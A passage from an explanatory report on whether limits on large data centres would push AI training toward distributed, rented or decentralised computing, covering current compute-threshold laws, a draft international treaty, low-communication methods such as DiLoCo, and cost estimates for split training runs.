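# Would limits on fixed computing sites shift AI training to distributed, rented or mobile computing?

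## What would a limit on fixed computing sites restrict?

Developers build their largest AI models in training runs, which are long computations in which thousands of specialised chips adjust a model's parameters (its internal numbers) until it performs well on a huge body of data. Most of these chips are in a small number of very large data centres. Because these sites are few and conspicuous, researchers and some governments see them as the place where a state could monitor, slow or stop AI development. This approach is called compute governance, where "compute" means computing power. But a rule that restricts large sites gives developers a reason to train elsewhere, whether in many small sites, on rented machines abroad, or perhaps on computers that can move. The strength of that reason depends on exactly what the rule limits.

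### Why the chips stand together

The size of a training run is usually measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations that the chips carry out. A chip's speed is measured in operations per second, and is commonly compared with that of Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines one H100-equivalent as 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At that rate, a single H100 would take about 320 years to carry out 10^25 FLOP (a one with 25 zeros), the size at which the European Union's rules for the largest models begin. Ten thousand H100s would take twelve days if they could all work at full speed on the same job.

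They can do that only if they exchange data quickly. In one common arrangement, each group of chips holds its own copy of the model, works through a share of the data and then averages its adjustments with those of the other groups. For a model with 405 billion parameters, the size of Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, one full set of adjustments at two bytes each comes to 810 gigabytes. How long that takes to send depends on the link's bandwidth, the amount of data it carries per second. Modern data centres have links of 400 gigabits per second or more, according to Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*; one such link would carry the 810 gigabytes in 16 seconds. A 100-megabit internet connection would take 18 hours, and a run repeats the exchange many thousands of times. (Low-communication methods, in which distant groups of chips exchange updates only occasionally,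 weaken this reason for keeping them together.)

Rahman gives two more reasons to train at one site. Staff can maintain all the hardware in one place, and chips that share memory cope better with faults, so the developer can save copies of the half-trained model less often. A single site needs only one grid connection, but it has to be very large. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) put the demand of the largest runs well above 100 megawatts, enough for some 80,000 households, and cited projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. Such demand makes a site conspicuous. It is also hard to meet in one location, which gives the owner a reason to use several.

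A building that draws so much power is hard to hide from satellites or the grid operator. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents. They say it is unclear whether sites with 1,000 could be found, and they expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. These are judgements from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organisation that wants a worldwide halt to the most advanced AI development. Rahman and Barnett also work there. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) finds that the vast majority of AI chips, weighted by performance, are still in relatively few large data centres. Barnett also explains that proposals target training rather than use because a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run.

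Some critics doubt that such limits would give governments much control over AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites Mueller's argument that AI compute is "just distributed computing", so governing it as a general capability would require total state control of the infrastructure for distributed computing, which he thinks is unrealistic at best. That argument is too strong while the largest training runs still need thousands of specialised chips from a handful of factories. It is harder to dismiss as a forecast, and the paper allows that governments could lose the ability to detect frontier training within a decade if distributed training keeps scaling.

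### Rules on the run, the cluster and the site

According to Rahman, two laws now impose requirements on AI developers based on the amount of computation used in a training run. The EU AI Act requires safety evaluations and adversarial testing for general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53 applies above 10^26 FLOP and requires developers to disclose their safety practices and report incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million. Neither law caps the size of a training run. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP (10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences), but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

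A training threshold of this kind counts operations wherever they happen. A developer who spreads a 10^26 FLOP training run over ten sites must file the same reports as one who uses a single site, but might escape notice if nobody adds up the parts. Kryś and colleagues describe how a developer could divide one run into smaller workloads and place them with different cloud providers, none of which would see the total. They call this compute structuring, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares it to the way money launderers split deposits to stay under a bank's reporting limit.

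Rules on clusters work differently, because an owner can change whether they apply by rearranging the hardware. Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) also included a rule of this kind. It required owners to report any cluster "physically co-located in a single datacenter" with links above 100 gigabits per second and a capacity of 10^20 operations per second, which is roughly 100,000 H100s at the 16-bit rate. An owner slightly over the capacity threshold could have openly avoided this report by dividing the chips between two data centres, though a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP would still have needed a separate report.

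The Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule, in the Federal Register (2024), removed this problem, apparently on purpose. It dropped the requirement that a cluster be in a single data centre, so two buildings with fast enough fibre between them could count as one cluster. It also raised the minimum link speed to 300 gigabits per second. The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies were over its thresholds at the time. The proposal's mandate came from Biden's order, which Trump revoked four months later.

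Governments could also restrict the site itself, by refusing a building permit, capping the power it may draw or withholding a grid connection. Such a limit affects everything the site does, since a cap on megawatts applies equally to a training run and a chatbot service. US federal policy currently encourages data centre construction. The White House's fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) describes an order that directs the Commerce Department to support qualifying projects, including data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new load, with measures such as loans, grants and tax incentives. But scarce power and slow permits already limit what developers can build, and Kryś and colleagues name both as obstacles. These obstacles give developers a reason to look for power elsewhere, but not to hide what they are doing.

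### The strictest published proposal

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which Rahman calls the most restrictive proposal in the literature, would set rules for both training runs and computing clusters. It aims to postpone superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every cognitive task, until someone knows how to build it safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and a technical body would carry out inspections. The treaty is not law, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for it does not exist.

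The treaty would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Developers have already passed that mark. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) cites an estimate that about 30 models had exceeded 10^25 by 2025. Further training of models that predate the treaty could use at most 10^23 FLOP. Runs above 10^22 FLOP but below these limits would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the facility.

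The registration threshold is far lower than anything the US government considered. Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents would have to be kept in a declared, monitored facility, whereas Biden's threshold was about 6,000 times higher. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. Countries would have 120 days to find and consolidate these clusters. They would also have to keep a registry of chip locations and serial numbers, update it at least every 90 days, and give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips.

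The number 16 comes partly from arithmetic. An H100 runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and Scher and colleagues assume that a run achieves half the theoretical speed:

16 chips × 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second

At that pace, 10^22 FLOP takes about a week and 10^24 FLOP takes two years, so one unregistered cluster is nearly useless for a banned run. But a hundred of them would finish the same run in a week if they could work together without losing efficiency, so the limit depends on preventing small clusters from being combined.

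The treaty would cover distributed computing as well as single sites. Its definition of a cluster includes chips in one place, chips in separate machines with total bandwidth above 25 gigabits per second between them (faster than nearly any connection outside a data centre), and chips at any distance that their owners have networked to perform workloads together. Owners could not rotate chips among sites to defeat monitoring or break up a cluster so that it falls outside the definition. The treaty would also restrict research into distributed training. A secret network of small clusters would clearly be illegal, but it is uncertain whether anyone could enforce the prohibition.

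MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges that an evader could gather thousands of chips in small, self-contained nodes, each below the registration threshold. If inspectors found one, its owner could deny that it was part of anything larger. MIRI has since added a memory limit to the definition to make such networks more expensive. In the original text, Scher and colleagues expected the 16-chip threshold to be hard to enforce, and chose it partly because a lower one would be even harder.

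This proposal would allow large data centres, but large clusters would be legal only in declared facilities. Private owners could keep these facilities, and existing models could continue to run there. A developer who left would be avoiding inspections and the ban on large training runs, rather than a shortage of permitted buildings.

### How a developer might respond

The simplest response is to comply. Under the two laws now in force, developers can do this by completing tests and paperwork, without making the model smaller. Under a ban, they would have to stop training or train a model below the threshold. The smaller model might not stay weaker for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, and Barnett reports estimates of up to a factor of sixty. Using better algorithms instead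 of more chips is already a form of substitution, which means replacing what a rule limits with something it doesn't limit that serves the same purpose. This substitution doesn't require moving any computing, and it is the main reason the draft treaty restricts research as well as hardware.

Other developers might split a training run across several locations. Kryś and colleagues distinguish two ways of doing this, which policy debates often confuse. In distributed training, a company or other central coordinator uses several distant sites, which is an option for a large company under a site limit. In decentralised training, many independent owners contribute machines over the internet with nobody in overall charge, which could leave a regulator with no obvious party to hold responsible.

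A developer that rents computing still uses chips at a fixed site, but someone else owns the site, and it may be under another country's law. Executive Order 14110, as published in the Federal Register, addressed this for US cloud companies. It directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring them to report foreign customers who used their services to train large models, including customers who came through foreign resellers. A developer might also move the machines, either by shipping chips to a new site or by mounting computers on something mobile. The draft treaty's notice period and its rule against rotating chips would restrict both.

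A developer can split, rent or move computing openly or in secret, and evidence about one does not carry over to the other. Kryś and colleagues note that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5, and they expect power shortages to make the practice more common. Those cases show that a rich company can join up large sites that it has no need to conceal. A developer evading a ban would have to use small sites and slow connections, obtain chips without leaving a trail, and rely on every technician's silence, all while intelligence agencies were looking. Likewise, proof that inspectors would catch a secret network would not show whether companies would openly spread out under a cap on power. Some conduct falls between the two, such as dividing a cluster to get under Biden's reporting threshold, which hides nothing and breaks no rule.

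In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) wrote that large training runs would probably stay in a few large data centres if there were no restrictions, but that violators of an international ban would probably work covertly, for instance by spreading a run over many sites. If that is right, the present concentration of chips is a poor guide to where a banned run would take place, and inspectors might have to watch even fairly small data centres. Scher and Thiergart give a site with 5,000 chips as an example of one that could take part in a large run.

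## How can one training run be split across distant sites?

A data centre with 5,000 chips can contribute to a larger training run only if the developer can combine its work with that of the other sites. The developer can either connect the sites with links so fast that the chips behave almost like a single cluster, or change the training method so that the sites send each other much less data. A large company with its own fibre-optic cables can use fast links, but small sites on ordinary internet connections have to rely on the second approach, called low-communication training, which has improved quickly since 2023.

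### Why ordinary training needs an exchange at every step

A training run consists of many thousands of steps. In each step, the chips process a batch of text, and the model predicts each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. The chips then compute a gradient, which measures how much, and in which direction, a small change to each parameter would change the model's error. They use the gradient to adjust the parameters, following a rule called an optimiser.

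Data-parallel training is the usual name for the arrangement in which nodes train copies of one model on separate shares of the data. In the simplest case, k nodes average their gradients at each step as follows:

g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₖ) / k

θ ← θ − γg

Here θ is the list of parameters, g₁ to gₖ are the nodes' gradients, and γ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the change. Every node applies the same average, so the copies stay identical, and the result is the same as if one machine had processed the whole batch. If the nodes skipped an exchange, their copies would differ, and the next gradients would be computed on different models. A gradient has one number for each parameter, so every exchange is about as large as the model.

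Training a large model across distant sites is impractical if they must exchange data hundreds of thousands of times over consumer internet connections. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates the time needed for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, at a typical consumer upload speed of 60 megabits per second. Each exchange would take about eight days, and the run needed about 235,000 exchanges, so training would take about 5,000 years.

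The expensive solution is to keep the same training method and connect the sites with long, high-capacity cables. DriveNets (2026), a networking company, announced in July that it had joined two data centres 52 miles apart with a link of 111.2 terabits per second and a delay of 0.9 milliseconds. At that rate, a full set of adjustments for Llama 3.1-405B would take about 0.06 seconds to send. The announcement is a supplier's claim about its own product, and its test compared two racks of chips at one site with two racks at different sites, which is much less demanding than a frontier run. The approach is still plausible for large companies, and Kryś and colleagues point to the unused fibre already in the ground across the United States. However, neither OpenAI nor Google has published the distances between the data centres it has used together.

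### DiLoCo, step by step

*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) describes a method that trains copies of a model separately for a while and then synchronizes them. The name stands for "distributed low-communication", and the method adapts an older technique for training models on many mobile phones without collecting their owners' data.

1. Every node starts from the same shared parameters, θ, and has its own portion of the training data.
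2. Each node trains its copy for H "inner" steps without contacting the others. Node i finishes with parameters θᵢ.
3. Each node sends the difference between its starting and finishing parameters: Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ.
4. The nodes average these differences: Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₖ) / k.
5. A second, "outer" optimiser uses the average to update the shared model, θ ← OuterOpt(θ, Δ), and every node begins the next round from the result.

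The simplest outer optimiser would subtract Δ from θ, which makes the new shared model the plain average of the nodes' models. Douillard and colleagues found that this performed poorly. They had more success with Nesterov momentum, a rule that remembers the direction of earlier rounds. With their settings, and in its usual form, it works like this:

v ← 0.9v + Δ

θ ← θ − 0.7(Δ + 0.9v)

The memory, v, starts at zero. Suppose one parameter begins a run at 5.0 and four nodes move it to 3.8, 4.0, 4.2 and 4.4. The average difference is 0.9, so plain averaging would set the parameter to 4.1. Momentum moves it by about 1.2 instead, to 3.8. The moves become larger if the nodes keep changing the parameter in the same direction in later rounds, while the memory of earlier rounds slows any change in direction.

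In the main experiment, eight nodes trained a model with 150 million parameters and exchanged differences every 500 steps. The model reached a perplexity of 15.02 (perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better). Data-parallel training with the same amount of computation reached 15.30, although its nodes communicated 500 times as often. A run that spread the same amount of computation over eight times as many successive steps reached 14.72, so DiLoCo used computation less efficiently, but that run took eight times as long.

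The method also worked over poor connections. When each node had a 50% chance of missing any given exchange, perplexity rose by only 2.1% in the harder test, where each node had a different kind of text. Waiting 1,000 steps between exchanges instead of 50 raised it by 2.9%. But the largest model tested had only 400 million parameters, and Douillard and colleagues noted that the best models of the time were about a thousand times larger.

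### What the saving is worth on a slow connection

The effect on a real connection depends on how long an exchange takes compared with the computing between exchanges. Take a model with 10 billion parameters whose nodes send each number in 8 bits. One update is 10 gigabytes, or 80 gigabits, and takes 800 seconds to send at 100 megabits per second. Suppose that each training step takes 23 seconds, which was roughly the pace of INTELLECT-1, a decentralised run of that size by the start-up Prime Intellect. If the nodes stop work during an exchange, then:

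idle share = exchange time / (H × step time + exchange time)

| Steps between exchanges | Computing time | Exchange time | Idle share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 s | 800 s | 97% |
| 100 | 2,300 s | 800 s | 26% |
| 500 | 11,500 s | 800 s | 7% |

The table includes the transfer in one direction only. If the averaged update must then return over the same link at the same speed, the idle share with 100 steps rises to 41%.

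The length of a step matters as much as the speed of the link. With the same connection and the same 100 steps, a node with ten times as many chips might finish each step in 2.3 seconds and then sit idle 78% of the time. Slow links therefore waste less of a small node's time than of a large one's. This is a problem for a rule that exempts small clusters, because those clusters can best manage with an ordinary connection.

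Larger models don't necessarily need much faster links. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) simulated the bandwidth needed for nodes to spend at least half their time computing. For a model the size of Llama 3.1-405B, with steps of 26 seconds, ordinary training needed 126.5 gigabits per second. DiLoCo needed 2 gigabits per second with an exchange every 100 steps, and 0.7 with one every 300. The lower figure is still seven times the speed of the connection in the example, but the simulation didn't include other researchers' improvements to the exchange itself.

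### Making the exchange smaller

One improvement is to compress the updates. Quantisation stores each number in fewer bits, and sparsification sends only some of the numbers, usually the largest. Both lose information, and if the same small changes go missing in every round, the model never learns from them. Error feedback prevents this. The node keeps a record, e, of whatever the compression left out, and adds it to the next update before compressing again:

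c = compress(Δᵢ + e)

e ← (Δᵢ + e) − c

The node sends the compressed update, c, and keeps the error, e, to add to the next round's update. If a parameter should change by 0.3 each round but the connection can carry only whole numbers, simple rounding would send zero every time. With error feedback, the node sends zero in the first round, when the unsent change is 0.3, and one in the second, when it is 0.6. After ten rounds, it has sent the correct total of three.

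The decentralised training run for Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, combined sparsification with error feedback. According to Rahman, this made the updates 146 times smaller with negligible loss of quality. If that factor is relative to 32-bit numbers, the same compression would shorten the 800-second exchange in the example to 22 seconds, about the length of one training step. After seeing this result, Rahman raised the compression factor in his own model of distributed training from 16 to 150.

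### Computing while the data travels

*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) reduced the waiting as well as the volume. The method divides the model into fragments of three layers (a layer is one stage of the model's calculation) and sends them at different times. The nodes still exchange each fragment only once every H steps. If H is 100 and there are two fragments, for example, the nodes would exchange the first after steps 100 and 200, and the second after steps 150 and 250. For a model with 24 layers, sending three layers at a time cuts the peak load on the connection by a factor of eight.

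The nodes also keep training while a fragment is on its way. When the averaged version arrives, each node blends it with its own newer version of the same layers. This works only if the delay is short. A delay of up to ten steps raised the model's error by less than 0.2%, and Douillard and colleagues advise keeping it to five or fewer.

The two changes work better together. In the worked example, sending the whole update takes the same time as 35 training steps, which is too long a delay, but sending an eighth of it takes 100 seconds, or between four and five steps. The nodes could send the eight parts one after another during the 2,300 seconds of computing and rarely have to wait.

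Finally, Douillard and colleagues reduced each number in the update to 4 bits without measurably harming the model. For a model with one billion parameters and a link of 1 gigabit per second, they calculated that ordinary training would take 109 hours and their method 0.88 hours. The total data sent fell from 441 terabytes to 1.1 terabytes, and the two models performed about equally well. But their main experiments used only two nodes, the easiest case for this kind of method.

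A standard DiLoCo run can also lose time because all the nodes have to wait if one has slower chips or loses its connection. In April, Douillard (2026) introduced Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind presents as a way to train across distant data centres. It divides a run into "islands" of computing that exchange data without waiting for each other, so a fault on one island need not stop the others. Rahman adds that a single run can mix different types of chip. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* replaces the exact average with repeated partial mixing. Some of this mixing happens while the nodes compute, but they stop for a second round that brings their copies closer together. Both methods would be useful to a company with several generations of hardware, or to anyone assembling a run from whatever chips were available.

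### Splitting the model itself

All these methods require each node to hold a complete copy of the model, so memory limits the size of model a small node can train. Ordinary training with 32-bit numbers needs about 12 bytes per parameter, four for the parameter itself and eight for the optimiser's records. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore needs 1,200 gigabytes, close to the 1,280 gigabytes that sixteen 80-gigabyte chips have together. DiLoCo needs two-thirds more memory than ordinary training because each node also stores the last shared model and the outer optimiser's records. Streaming DiLoCo avoids most of this increase by keeping the extra data in cheaper memory until a fragment needs it.

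A developer can get around the limit by dividing the model among nodes. In pipeline parallelism, one node holds the first few layers and sends its intermediate results, called activations, to the node with the next few. Corrections then pass back through the nodes in reverse order. Every training step requires these exchanges, so the nodes can't put them off for hundreds of steps as they can with DiLoCo's updates.

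Nodes spend a smaller share of their time on communication when a model's layers are wider, because doubling the width doubles the size of the activations but roughly quadruples the computing within each layer. The start-up Pluralis Research further reduces communication by compressing the activations by up to a factor of 100. Epoch AI reports that Pluralis has trained a model with 8 billion parameters in this way and one with 7.5 billion through a network of volunteers.

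Other designs use mixture-of-experts models, in which only a few of many sub-networks ("experts") process each token. Normally, each token has to be sent to the chips that hold its experts. *Parallax* (Durbin, 2026) proposes that each participant hold some of the experts in full and small approximations of the rest. Tokens can then stay where they are, while the participants with the full experts update the approximations in the background. The paper is an unreviewed draft, and the method is far from established.

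### Why reinforcement learning spreads more easily

Developers usually improve a trained model further with reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the optimiser makes the better attempts more likely. Writing the attempts takes more chip time than computing the gradients. It also suits scattered machines, because a machine that only writes attempts receives a copy of the model and sends back text, with no gradients to exchange. Even an attempt of 10,000 tokens is only tens of kilobytes.

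Sending new versions of the model to the nodes takes longer. A model with 32 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, is 64 gigabytes and takes 85 minutes to send over a 100-megabit-per-second connection. Developers reduce the waiting by letting nodes keep writing attempts with a version that is a few steps old, often two to five, while the next version arrives.

Prime Intellect used this approach to train INTELLECT-2 from an existing model with 32 billion parameters. More than 800 nodes contributed attempts. The developers discarded any group of attempts that all received the same score, because such a group provides no training signal, so they needed more attempts. The nodes that wrote attempts did four times as much computing as those that trained the model.

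A limit on large sites would therefore constrain reinforcement learning less than initial training, at least where nodes can hold the model. But someone still has to train the initial model, and that stage needs the most communication.

### The penalty for adding nodes

Low-communication training becomes less efficient as the number of nodes grows, because each node learns from different data and moves the parameters in a slightly different direction. Rahman compares this to two walkers descending parallel valleys, where the point halfway between them may be on top of the hill between the valleys.

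Charles and colleagues measured the effect by training models of up to 10 billion parameters. All versions of a given size processed the same amount of text, and the DiLoCo nodes exchanged updates every 30 steps. The table shows how much the model's error on new text changed compared with data-parallel training.

| Parameters | 2 nodes | 4 nodes | 8 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
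| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

More nodes made the result worse at every size, apart from a tie between one and two nodes at 10 billion parameters, but the penalty was smaller for larger models. With two nodes, the larger models were even slightly better than those from ordinary training. Charles and colleagues also fitted a formula for the error, L, in terms of the number of parameters, N, and the number of nodes, k:

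L ≈ 19.2 × N^(−0.0985) × k^0.0116

By this formula, doubling the number of nodes raises the error by about 0.8%. Even a small increase matters, because developers need a great deal of extra computing to reduce the error by a few per cent. Epoch AI estimates, from the same experiments, that going from one node to eight has roughly the same effect as losing a third of the computing.

In the original DiLoCo experiments, going from eight nodes to 64 multiplied the computing by eight but improved perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96.

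It is unclear whether the penalty would vanish for very large models. Charles and colleagues fitted separate curves for each number of nodes, and the simplest of these imply that four nodes should slightly outperform ordinary training at 10 billion parameters. In the actual run, four nodes did slightly worse. The curves also underestimate the error at that size by about 3%, roughly ten times the difference between four-node and ordinary training, so they are poor evidence about models 40 times larger. The experiments also give no direct evidence about runs with hundreds or thousands of nodes.

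### The runs so far

Several start-ups have used these methods outside the laboratory.

| Run | Model | Method | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | 10 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | DiLoCo over the internet, with machines on different continents; 8-bit exchange every 100 steps | 38 minutes of computing, then 7 minutes of exchange (Epoch AI) |
| INTELLECT-2 (Prime Intellect) | 32 billion parameters, reinforcement learning only | Over 800 nodes, using slightly outdated versions of the model | Completed, but of doubtful quality (Kryś and colleagues) |
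| Protocol Model (Pluralis) | 8 billion parameters | Model divided by layers, with compressed activations | Completed (Epoch AI) |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI) | 72 billion parameters | Sparse updates with error feedback | 94.5% of time spent computing (Rahman) |

INTELLECT-1 was idle about 16% of the time, less than the 26% in the worked example. Its connections must have been faster, since moving 10 gigabytes in seven minutes takes at least 190 megabits per second. Covenant-72B is more impressive, because its nodes were idle only 5.5% of the time with a model seven times larger, and without the overlapping that Streaming DiLoCo allows. Bandwidth is evidently no longer the main obstacle at this scale. 0G Labs claims an even larger run, with 107 billion parameters, but this is the company's own account.

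The quality of the models is harder to judge. Kryś and colleagues note that the early decentralised models did worse on benchmarks than others of similar size. That comparison is a little unfair, since a model's ability also depends on how much computing was used to train it. Epoch AI puts INTELLECT-1 at about the same level as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a model with far fewer parameters that was trained at around the same time with a similar amount of computing. This suggests that spreading the training across sites did little to reduce the model's ability.

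Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 appeared to do worse than the model it started from. They can't tell whether decentralised training was the cause, because the problem may lie in reinforcement learning methods that centralised developers also use.

All of these projects were small compared with frontier training runs. In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest decentralised runs that trained a model from scratch had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of its estimate for the largest models, such as xAI's Grok 4. Even the draft treaty's ban, which starts at 10^24 FLOP, would not have applied to them. But decentralised runs are getting closer to that threshold. Covenant AI's network, the largest that Epoch AI found in operation, was performing about 9 × 10^17 useful operations per second. At that rate, it would pass 10^24 FLOP in 13 days.

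The developers worked in the open, so these runs do not test whether distributed training can be hidden. They also do not show that developers prefer distributed training. Prime Intellect used reinforcement learning again for its next model, INTELLECT-3, but on a larger scale and in a centralised cluster.

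## How large could a split run become, and what would it cost?

The size and cost of a split run depend on how small the sites are and what connects them. A company with large campuses and its own fibre could split a run a hundred times larger than any known today, at little extra cost. Volunteers who pool machines over the internet have managed runs about a thousandth the size of the largest. A rich developer with many small, hidden sites could manage larger runs than the volunteers, but the price would rise very steeply.

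### Large campuses on private fibre

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, published in October 2025, describes a hypothetical training run that draws 10 gigawatts. Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that tracks the computing used for AI, chose this figure because training clusters are on course to reach it by about 2030. That is more power than the largest US power plant can produce, so very few places could supply it. The institute therefore identified 23 gas-fired plants in the eastern United States that each have 300 to 800 megawatts to spare. The scenario puts a data centre near each plant and connects the data centres in a ring with 4,800 kilometres of fibre.

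The 23 plants have 10,031 megawatts to spare in total, so the run would need nearly all of it. Epoch AI concedes that these particular plants probably couldn't supply that much, and uses them only to show that the region has enough power spread across separate sites.

The sites would hold about 3.7 million chips. Working at 30% of their theoretical speed for 100 days, the chips would perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP, a hundred times the estimated training compute of xAI's Grok 4. They would train a model with 72 trillion parameters, of which 4 trillion would be active for any one token. The sites would average their gradients at every step, as in ordinary data-parallel training, so the model would lose no quality, but they might not be able to do this fast enough.

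A developer can't simply use huge batches to reduce the number of exchanges, because beyond a certain size more text per step adds little. Epoch AI extrapolates from published experiments to a useful maximum of 1.1 billion tokens. With 2,000 trillion tokens of text, that means 1.8 million steps of about 4.8 seconds each. The time for one exchange is then:

data: 72 × 10^12 parameters × 16 bits ≈ 1.15 × 10^15 bits

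sending: 1.15 × 10^15 bits ÷ 6 × 10^15 bits per second ≈ 0.19 s

travel: 4,800 km × 5 microseconds per km ≈ 0.02 s

Together these come to just under 5% of a step, so the run would take at most five extra days. The delay would be shorter if the chips began sending some results before finishing the step.

A link of 6 petabits per second has 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a modern transatlantic cable. Epoch AI estimates that the whole network would cost $410 million, with about $290 million for fibre and $120 million for switches. That is less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres, which is about $90 billion. The chips and their racks would cost another $150 billion.

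The batch size is the weakest of these assumptions, since DeepSeek-V3 used at most 63 million tokens per step. Smaller batches would mean shorter steps and more frequent exchanges. But the company could buy more bandwidth, and the network is such a small part of the total cost that doubling its capacity would not change the total much. There is also some practical evidence from May 2025, when Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

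A limit on the size of each site would have to be quite low to obstruct such a run. If a government capped every site at 100 megawatts, the company would need 100 sites instead of 23. Switches would cost about $5 million per site, and the whole network would cost about $800 million if the ring stayed the same length, still less than 1% of the cost of construction. The racks' network ports would be a tighter constraint. On Epoch AI's figures, a 300-megawatt site has ports for 44 petabits per second. A 100-megawatt site would have about 15, and the links to its two neighbours would need 12 of them, leaving little for traffic inside the site. A run across 1,000 or more sites would require different methods, and Epoch AI sees hardly any advantage in sites that small, "except perhaps for concealing them".

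Companies would still rather build one large campus. A network has more links that can fail, it needs permits from several states, and a future training method might require more communication than the fibre can carry. Epoch AI expects companies to use single sites up to about a gigawatt and to link several for runs above 10 gigawatts, in large part because utilities are reluctant to commit so much power to one customer and requests to connect more than 200 megawatts take over 55 months. Microsoft already plans to join data centres in different regions for training. A cap of a few hundred megawatts per site would therefore push companies to link sites, which they are preparing to do anyway, and would do little to limit the size of their runs.

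### Volunteers on the internet

People and small companies who pool their machines have no private fibre and far fewer chips. Epoch AI's review of December 2025 found that the largest decentralised runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier runs had grown fivefold a year. If both rates continued, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years, in 2031.

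Epoch AI estimates how long the networks could keep growing by looking at two other projects. At its peak, Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, performed 2.43 × 10^18 operations per second. At that rate, a 100-day run would use about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly as much as GPT-4's training run. Bitcoin's network has about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money would pay for an AI site of about a gigawatt, enough for a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. On this basis, decentralised runs could become 50 to 5,000 times larger than they were.

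According to the review, growth at the current pace could last three to six years, but this seems too long. If split runs grew 20-fold a year, they would be 50 times larger in about 16 months and 5,000 times larger in less than three years. By then, frontier runs would have grown nearly 100-fold at their own pace, and even a network as large as Bitcoin's would still be behind the frontier.

The comparison with Folding@home also overstates what a split run could achieve, because it ignores the penalty for adding nodes. Epoch AI extrapolates the results of Charles and colleagues from eight nodes to 10,000, and estimates that such a run would need six times as many operations as a centralised one to produce an equally good model. At that rate, a split run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP would only match a centralised run of about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

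At the end of 2025 the world had about 15.7 million H100-equivalents of AI computing, and Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced frontier developers probably used less than half of it. Most of the rest doesn't belong to people who might volunteer it. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71% of the total, according to Epoch AI.

Covenant-72B, the one large run completed since the review, used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP by Rahman's figure, which is within the range the review had already recorded. One run over a few months can't establish a trend, but it gives no reason to expect volunteer networks to reach the frontier this decade. These networks matter more for rules with low thresholds. A rule that can be enforced only in large data centres can't control models small enough for volunteer networks to train, and the size of model they can train is rising.

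### A rich developer with many small sites

Rahman considers someone with much more money than the volunteers and a reason to hide. The developer keeps every site within the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents, connects them at 100 megabits per second and trains for up to two years. Rahman built a simulator that finds the cheapest network able to reach a given total under these conditions. Its results use three measures of the same run:

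- **Operations performed** are all the arithmetic that the chips do to train the model.
- **Centralised equivalent** is what those operations would be worth at a single site. It is lower because training in separate places is less efficient.
- **Quality-adjusted computing** is the size of a well-planned run at a single site that would produce an equally good model.

To get from the first to the second, Rahman multiplies by an efficiency factor, η, with up to four parts:

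η = η_H × η_comp × η_rep × η_act

The first part, η_H, is the loss from letting the copies of the model train separately between exchanges, usually 2–10%. Compressing the updates (η_comp) loses another 1%. The third part, η_rep, covers the disagreement among copies that have learned from different text. This is usually the largest loss, and can leave as little as 15% of the computing. The last part applies only when a copy is divided between sites, which then have to compress the activations they send each other.

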